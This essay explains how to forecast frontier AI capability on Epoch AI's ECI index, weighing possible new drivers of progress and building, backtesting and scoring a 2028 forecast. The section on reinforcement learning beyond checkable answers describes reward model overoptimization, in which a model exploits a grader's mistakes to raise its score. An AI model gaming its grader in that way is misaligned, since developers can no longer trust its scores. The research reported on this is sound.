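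Reasoning models would have done well on these tests in late 2024, because OpenAI could multiply their compute, had measured the returns and had plenty of room to scale further. Adoption took little more than a year. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become a standard major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Capsule networks would have failed the tests in 2017, because they had good results on handwritten digits but no measured gain from scale.

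### Learning from deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, and the model loses what it learned in a session when that session ends. With continual learning, it would update its parameters from its own work. The essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes this from releasing new versions more often, which can feel similar to users. Frequent releases only deliver the gains from existing drivers sooner, so they shouldn't count as a new driver.

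The main reason to want continual learning is that nobody can practise some kinds of work at scale. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI has improved more slowly at operating a computer than at writing code because a task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A task is grindable if developers can run it thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of common websites, at some expense, but not of a lawsuit, an election or a new company, where the result takes months or years and happens once.

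Models already learn quickly within a session, so developers could make sessions longer. Patel takes this seriously, but calculates that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. At that rate, a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes. Compressing that memory would help, and researchers have several working methods for doing so.

Moving the lessons into the model's parameters saves memory but takes far more data. The coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from what users do, but that model learns only which edits people accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. One person's working week provides far less data.

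Patel describes two possible remedies. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that still has the whole session in its context acts as a teacher. The original model attempts a task without that context, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Nobody has to grade the outcome, and every token provides some information. The other, more speculative remedy is what Patel calls dreaming. The model would build simulations of the work it has seen and practise in them, which would give developers a new way to use compute. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, similarly simulated dozens of games for each real step, so after two hours of play on an unfamiliar Atari game it could probably beat a human novice.

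Any update to a model's parameters risks catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material overwrites older skills. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. However, the best-known evidence for that algorithm is about a different problem. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units prevents this. Their networks were also tiny compared with a frontier language model.

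Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, learning from deployment becomes more valuable and dreaming less so, because a model's own simulation would leave out much of what it needs to learn.

Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users and does nothing to improve the model. Making all of it useful for training would at most double the compute that improves models, which is a small gain for a main driver of progress. The value would have to come from information that developers can't get elsewhere, and even that would have diminishing returns, because a thousand copies of a consulting agent would learn many of the same lessons.

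Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and pass on what it learned to the base model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) earlier gave a reason to expect a longer wait. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to teach models separate skills, such as building financial models in Excel. That would be a poor investment if a humanlike learner were close. The AI companies may just have wanted the revenue in the meantime, but the spending is still weak evidence that they didn't expect such a learner soon.

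### Work that no program can grade

Reinforcement learning could spread to more kinds of work without continual learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, January 2026) reported that major gains were still coming from more reinforcement learning compute. A later interview, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, covers a move from verifiable rewards towards usefulness in messy real work.

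Developers can replace the checking program with a grader, often another model that works through a list of criteria. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses such lists for testing, and a developer could train on similar ones. It presents 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories, withholds what each laboratory did next, and has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria. Both interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it, and training is more likely to fix that than a lack of knowledge.

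Lists of criteria also provide more information per attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may give it a single bit after thousands or millions of tokens. If the model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt, because nearly every result is the expected failure. Grading an attempt on twenty separate criteria can give up to 20 bits.

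The danger is that a model learns to please the grader. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained graders to imitate a larger model, which stood in for human judgment, and then used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's score from those graders. The score from the larger model followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

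where *d* measures how far the language model had moved from its starting point. *R* rises, peaks when *d* is e^(*α*/*β* − 1), and then falls as the model exploits the grader's mistakes. Larger graders had a smaller *β*, so developers could train for longer before the peak. For this candidate, then, more compute eventually does harm unless the graders improve too.

The graders are still poor at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident in their preference. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

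### Large teams of agents

In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That is a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is weaker evidence that large teams of agents can find new ideas, though the agents still did a large amount of work.

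Developers can multiply the number of agents. But one run shows the result for only one number of agents, so we can't tell from it whether 1,000 would have been enough. If each agent worked alone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 agents would have about a 10% chance of solving the problem and 10,000 would have about a 63% chance.

That calculation works for mathematics because a computer can check a proof. Without a reliable check, a larger team also produces more wrong answers that pass review. If 10,000 attempts include one correct answer, and a reviewer mistakenly accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about 100 wrong answers still have to be ruled out.

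Agents that cooperate can do better than this by dividing the work and sharing partial results, but coordination also causes problems. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Theo Browne, who found that GPT-6.2 Astra managed its helper agents fairly well but stopped two hours into a job to ask which internal video file one of them should write to. Larger teams also can't shorten every step. Ten thousand agents can run more experiments at once, but they all have to wait for the results before planning the next round.

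Agent teams are one way of using inference compute, so a forecaster should not count their gains again on top of the gains from inference compute. Counting them separately would make sense if each tenfold increase in compute added far more for cooperating agents than the 400 Elo points it adds for independent attempts.

### New pretraining data and methods

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for other models to train on, and researchers have measured its returns fairly well. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones.

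This equals four to six years of progress at the 1.5-fold yearly gain from better text that Patel and Han's results imply. But a developer can make the change only once, and may have made it already. It is better to model it as a level shift than as a new growth rate.

Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and would rather have agents learn from their own experience. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues also showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models can deteriorate when each generation trains only on text generated by the previous one, because rare features of the original data gradually disappear. Developers can avoid that by keeping human text in the training data, but rewriting existing text still adds little new information about the world.

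Better model designs are harder to assess from outside. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to *OpenAI's chief scientist finds AI's pace surprisingly slow, promises to fix that*. The medium term presumably includes 2027. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in the following months, which makes the promise more credible. But Pachocki gave no number or method, so a forecaster can't score the promise or tell how much of the improvement he expected from pretraining.

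### AI systems doing AI research

AI-run research could improve every other driver, so its effect should appear in the overall pace of progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, while people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

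By late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's role differently. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models.

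The two accounts can both be true. Suppose a company's index rises by 14 points a year, but would have slowed to 10 without AI help because further improvements are getting harder to find. AI then contributes 4 points a year, which makes it a major factor even though progress hasn't sped up. The pace may also have changed since the report. The October finding is stronger evidence about pace because it includes a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about the company's success. Frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

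METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled suggests that results may differ between companies. A forecaster should therefore not treat Google's October report as a finding about the whole industry.

### Choosing experiments

Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming, on eight open-ended AI research tasks such as selecting pretraining data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, carried out all the experiments. Each run was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

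A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards.

Growth in final scores did not speed up. Measured against the expert's result and ignoring the compute used, the scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The difference between this and the three-month doubling can arise because each extra hour brings a smaller gain. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds a tenth of the expert's final score. A model that finishes 10% above the expert would have matched the expert after 20 hours, and one that finishes 20% above would have done so after 10. Their multipliers are 2 and 4, although one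 finishes only slightly ahead of the other. Quoting the three-month doubling alone would greatly exaggerate how fast the quality of AI-run research is improving.

The multiplier is still valuable if compute is scarce. In the earlier simple model, where labour and experimental compute matter equally, 2.3 times the effective compute makes discovery about 1.5 times as fast. If better methods supply half of capability growth, capability grows about a quarter faster overall. Both estimates assume that the advantage applies to all AI research and that human experts previously chose every experiment.

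Real research often has no ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A similar fall would leave Opus 5.5 barely ahead of the experts. The sample is too small to rule out chance, and the comparison is biased against the models because the experts had kept access to the scores. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that the trend may hold even if the multipliers are lower.

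Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions by models or in the human submissions, so the tasks may not require invention. In transcripts, the strongest human experts checked how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models are getting better at predicting an experiment's score from its description, which would let them skip some runs. If the current trend continues, their predictions would be nearly as accurate as random noise allows by October 2030.

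TasteVal gives models the problem, and they are weaker at choosing one themselves. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much their result might matter by putting it into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automation of AI research. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the rate they measured on one chip also applies to frontier research.

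### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept much of this evidence and still expect AI-run research to run out of easy gains. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years, and that developers could automate pretraining research on architecture and data selection in two to three years. Agents can optimise training speed and cost per answer because both are easy to measure. But Lambert expects this to make experiments easier without making models "dramatically different in nature", and thinks the easiest efficiency gains will be captured within a few years. On that view, progress from AI-run research would follow an S-curve with a fairly low ceiling.

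Bottlenecks may slow it before then. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines points out that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because the work is still limited by whatever the model does badly. At Google, 12% of code changes need no human. If AI made those changes instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that the whole job would go only 1.14 times as fast. The true effect is probably larger, because AI also helps with the other 88%.

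In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten describes the opposing argument that once an agent is even slightly better than people at AI research, developers could run hundreds of thousands of copies and overcome every other limit. In the simple model, a hundredfold increase in labour makes discovery ten times as fast with no extra compute. The disagreement is largely about whether that model is right. Adding agents will help a great deal if researchers can replace large experiments with careful thought and small tests, but most of the added agents will be waiting for chips if each discovery needs at least one large training run.

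Lambert's forecast allows for two or three years of faster progress, so continued acceleration in 2027 would not refute it. The two sides disagree more about what happens after the engineering gains run out and whether agents will have learned to choose good problems by then.

### A driver missing from the list

Few forecasters named reasoning models in advance. Leopold Aschenbrenner was an exception. In *Situational Awareness*, published three months before OpenAI previewed o1, he argued that letting models think for much longer could be worth several tenfold increases in pretraining compute.

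We can ask whether a careful list of candidates made two years before each of the four earlier switches would have included the next driver. A 2010 list would probably have included deep networks. A 2020 list would probably have missed the move to more text, since larger models were the better choice under the best scaling law available. It is debatable whether the other two lists would have included transformers and reasoning models. If two of the four lists would have missed, the Jeffreys prior gives a 50% chance that the next list will miss too. That chance would be 30% with one miss and 70% with three.

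Roughly half of the 45% chance of a switch within two years should therefore go to a driver not considered here, which leaves about 22% for the listed candidates together. No single candidate should get most of that 22%. Reinforcement learning on ungraded work and AI-run research have the best evidence of near-term gains. Continual learning could add more than either, but it has the least evidence of gains outside narrow uses.

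| Candidate | Input | Measured returns | Room to grow | Main bottleneck | Time to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from deployment | Hours of real work | Mostly narrow uses, such as autocomplete | Large, if the information is new | Learning from little data, and forgetting | Probably after 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning beyond checkable answers | Graded attempts | Rise, then fall as models exploit the grader | Large, if graders improve | Quality of graders | Under way |
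| Large teams of agents | Number of agents | One major success, but no curve | Limited by chips and cost | Checking and coordination | Under way in mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
| New pretraining data and methods | Compute and rewritten text | 5 to 10 times faster training, once | Moderate for rewriting, unknown for new designs | New information, and chips | Short, since developers can use existing systems |
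| AI-run research | AI labour and experiments | 2.3 times an expert's compute efficiency, perhaps half that without a clear score | Disputed | Choosing problems, and compute for experiments | Partly in use, with the effect on pace disputed |

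## Putting a forecast together and checking it

A forecaster can combine the trend slopes, the switch rate and the limits on each driver into a single forecast. This example forecasts the frontier ECI score at the end of 2028, starting from the 166 that Lee reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September 2026. Hong reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index by November. At 14 points a year, the frontier should have reached about 169 by early December. Anyone with a newer score can move the whole forecast up or down by that score's distance from this trend line.

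### Three paths

On the middle path, the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year, as it has since the first reasoning models. On the slow path, the yearly gain falls back to the older rate of 6 points. On the fast path, it rises to about 20 points, which is 14 multiplied by 1.4, the speed-up METR estimated when it included other developers' models as well as Anthropic's.

The slope could change at any time. To keep the arithmetic simple, the forecast ignores changes after 2027, which would have little time to affect the score, and treats all earlier ones as happening in the middle of 2027. Every path therefore gains 14 points a year until mid-2027, when it reaches 177.

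| Path | Points a year from mid-2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope falls back | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Slope holds | 14 | 184 | 198 |
| Slope rises | 20 | 187 | 207 |

### Weights from a switch rate and a limit

The weights depend on two probabilities. One is the chance that a new driver arrives during 2027. Counting all four switches since 2012 gives 27%, and counting only the two that clearly raised scores gives 16%. The higher figure may be better because AI help may already be speeding up Anthropic's research.

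The forecast also needs an estimate of the chance that a limit slows the current drivers by the end of 2027. Reinforcement learning may already have caught up with total training compute, and OpenAI's fast pretraining gains may come from a backlog that will run out. But the frontier did not slow in 2026, and the chip shortage looks more likely to become a limit around 2030. A reasonable estimate is 40%, based on judgment rather than a formula.

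If the two events are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives four cases.

| | No new driver | New driver |
|---|---|---|
| Limit slows the current drivers | Slope falls back: 29% | Slope holds: 11% |
| No limit yet | Slope holds: 44% | Slope rises: 16% |

The slope holds in two of these cases, which have a combined probability of 55%. A new driver raises the slope only if the old ones keep going. Otherwise it makes up for their slowdown. Treating the old drivers' slowdown and the arrival of a new one as independent is a simplification, because developers look harder for a new driver when an old one slows. Accounting for this would shift some probability from the slow and fast paths to the middle one.

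The mean is 0.29 × 186 + 0.55 × 198 + 0.16 × 207, or about 196.

The 80% range also has to allow for uncertainty within each path. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model is 166 to 176 at the end of 2026. If its two edges keep moving at the rates they had in late 2026, the interval will be about 192 to 210 at the end of 2028, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Giving each path a bell curve with that spread, and adding the curves in proportion to their weights, puts a tenth of the probability below 184 and a tenth above 207.

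### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Mean | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 184–207 |
| Chance of a limit is 20% | 198 | 187–208 |
| Chance of a limit is 80% | 191 | 181–203 |
| Chance of a new driver is 16% | 195 | 183–205 |
| Chance of a new driver is 40% | 197 | 185–208 |
| Slow path gains 11 points a year | 198 | 190–207 |
| Fast path gains 28 points a year | 198 | 184–217 |
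| Slopes change at the start of 2027 | 195 | 180–209 |

The estimated chance of a limit has the largest effect on the mean. Changing either probability by ten percentage points moves the mean by only about one point, but people can reasonably disagree much more about limits than about the switch rate. The chance of a switch is 16% if we count two past switches and 40% if we count seven, whereas a committed pessimist might put the chance of a limit at 80% and a committed optimist at 20%. Even if they also took opposite views of the switch rate, their means would be 190 and 199.

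The ends of the range depend more on the slopes than on the weights. Using the older rate without GPT-4, 11 points a year, for the slow path raises the lower end by 6 points. Doubling the current slope on the fast path raises the upper end by 10 points. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend less time refining the switch rate and more estimating how much a new driver could add.

### Backtests across the 2024 switch

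In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0. Extending the older slope of 6 points a year from there gives about 142 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the forecast was more than 20 points too low, a gap equivalent to about four doublings of the time horizon.

Even this backtest uses some hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted the 6-point slope to models released up to February 2025. The records available in June 2024 had risen by only 2.3 points a year. Continuing at that rate gives a forecast of about 135, which misses by 28 points.

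Ho and colleagues' backtest, which began just before the first reasoning models arrived, came much closer than the 6-point line, which was already 13 points too low when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The most likely reason is that their forecast started with a steeper slope. In their data, the frontier was rising by the equivalent of about 8 ECI points a year even before April 2024. Their test also ended after one year, before most of the error from a wrong slope could build up.

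The 14-point line passes within about half a point of Claude Fable 5's score, but this isn't evidence that it forecasts well, because Epoch AI used that score to fit the line. A fairer test uses only the data up to GPT-5. A line fitted to the six reasoning models that had set records by then also rises 14 points a year. It predicts 162.1 for June 2026 and 166.2 for late September, and the actual scores were 162.5 and 166. Epoch AI has since recalculated the index, so a forecaster in August 2025 would have seen slightly different figures, but the result is still impressive for a line through six points.

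Ho and colleagues published their own forecast in late 2025, so it can't have benefited from hindsight. They projected that the frontier would reach 4.4 on their scale by October 2028. That is about 192 on the ECI scale, when converted using the two models that fix that scale, and the same line reaches 165.5 in late September 2026.

Straight lines have therefore worked very well when the capability trend stayed in one regime and badly when a new driver raised it.

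### Correcting the forecast

The three-path method would also have failed if used in June 2024. With an old slope of 6 and a fast path 1.4 times as steep, its highest path would have reached only about 145 two years later. The method allowed for a switch to a steeper path, but the increase in slope was far too small, and it left out the jump in level that came with reasoning models.

The 2028 forecast has the same weakness. A reasonable correction is to move half of the fast path's weight to a new path, in which a switch as large as the one to reasoning models adds a jump of 4.7 points and doubles the slope to 28. The new path ends at 223. Including it raises the mean to 197 and widens the 80% range to 184–211, but the median stays at about 196 because the new path has a weight of only 8%.

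If the time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles with every five ECI points, the range of scores corresponds to time horizons from about three months of one person's work to about ten years, and the mean score to roughly a year and a half. This conversion has held so far. From Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by 16 points while the time horizon doubled about three times. But METR can't yet measure tasks anywhere near this long, so these lengths only give a sense of scale.

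### Common mistakes

One mistake is to extend the fastest recent stretch. Between GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the record rose by 5.5 points in 77 days, or 26 points a year. Extending that pace from April gives nearly 173 for late September, which is 7 points too high, and 232 for the end of 2028. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a similar case after the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the time horizon doubled every month, it would grow from 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or 5.3 years of full-time work. The essay calls this unlikely but worth examining. In November, however, recent models could finish tasks of only about a week. A forecaster can catch this mistake by refitting the trend without the last one or two models. If the slope changes a lot, the faster pace was mostly noise or release timing.

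A real improvement can also mislead a forecaster who mistakes a one-off jump for a new rate. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to o1 that December, the record rose at about 26 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 168 a year later, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155. Forecasters can spot the error when later models fall below the extended line and settle on a flatter one. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 capabilities* reports a score of 162.0 on Anthropic's own index in September 2026, exactly on the trend line for the Mythos era. That is mild evidence, from only one release, that the pace since Mythos was lasting.

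Forecasters also go wrong by tracking a measure tied to one driver. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI rose by 27 points. Indices for single subjects can also diverge. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, a six-point gap equal to about five months of progress at the current rate. Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1 still led the software engineering index with 167. When a narrow measure and a broad one diverge, the forecaster should find out what is moving the broad one before relying on either trend.

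The last common mistake is to assume that progress will end when its main driver reaches a known limit. Reinforcement learning compute should have caught up with total training compute in the autumn of 2025, but the frontier rose by almost 16 points from GPT-5 Pro that October to GPT-6 Astra the following September. Forecasts that make this mistake are easy to recognise because they give a date for the limit but no probability that another source of progress will compensate.

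### Signs of a new switch

The ECI alone will be slow to show which path AI is on. At the end of 2027, the slow and fast paths in the first table are only 7 points apart, and a single score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. Only a switch as large as the one to reasoning models would stand out by then, with a score of about 195.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting a faster trend on invented data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months if every developer sped up, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the trials in which nothing had changed. If the chance of a switch in a given quarter is 8%, in line with the base rate, and the method always detects one, an alarm raises that chance to only about 18%, because false alarms are much more common than switches. The method could also miss a real change. On the historical record,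 it measured a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024, just below its threshold of two.

An alarm deserves more weight if it comes with some of these signs:

- Two record-setting models in a row score above Epoch AI's extended prediction interval. Its upper edge is about 185 in mid-2027 and 193 at the end of that year.
- A new kind of model gains at least ten points over another with about the same pretraining loss, as o1 did over GPT-4o.
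- A developer publishes results at several levels of a new input, such as hours of experience on the job, and capability keeps rising.
- Competitors adopt the method within about a year.
- Progress speeds up on work that current training neglects, such as the unusual problems in WeirdML or tasks that require judgment.

One sign of the slow path would be a best score below the same interval, meaning below 173 in mid-2027 or below 179 at the end of that year. Before that, OpenAI's pretraining loss might return to its old rate of decline, a sign that the company had used up its backlog. That would slow the ECI's growth only if reinforcement learning and inference didn't speed up in response.

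### Scoring the forecast in 2029

A forecaster should write down exactly what will count as the result. For this forecast, it is the highest general ECI score of any model released by 31 December 2028, as Epoch AI publishes it on 1 April 2029. The delay allows time for late releases to be scored, since Epoch AI doesn't score a model until it has results from at least four benchmarks. The forecast specifies the general score because a model can have a higher score in mathematics alone.

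Recalculation also shifts old scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September 2026 data. Epoch AI may also revisit the two models that fix the scale. If it does, a forecaster can convert the published frontier score *x* back to today's scale:

adjusted score = 130 + 20 × (*x* − *s*) / (*g* − *s*)

Here *s* and *g* are the new scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If they become 129 and 151 and the frontier score is 200, the adjusted score is 194.5. The conversion magnifies errors because it uses a 20-point gap to scale a distance of more than 60 points. A one-point error in the gap moves a score of 197 by about 3 points, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is worth recording as a further reference point.

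The interval score is a standard way to score a forecast range. For an 80% range, it equals the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. A good baseline to compare against is the 14-point trend alone. With a standard deviation of 5 points, its 80% range for the end of 2028 is 191–204.

| Actual score | Trend alone, 191–204 | Weighted paths, 184–211 |
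|---|---|---|
| 182 | 103 | 47 |
| 198 | 13 | 27 |
| 208 | 53 | 27 |

If the trend continues, the more complicated forecast will score worse than the simpler one because its wider range was unnecessary. A single result can't show whether someone's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. Publishing a similar forecast every six months gives more results to score, although forecasts that cover the same change of driver will tend to be wrong together.

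Because the ECI has no natural unit, a forecast could be right about the index and still mislead people about what AI can do. Forecasters can reduce this risk by adding a question that doesn't depend on the index's scale. For example, they could estimate the probability that by the end of 2028 a model will meet Epoch AI's employee standard on the work tasks Hong used, and score that estimate separately.
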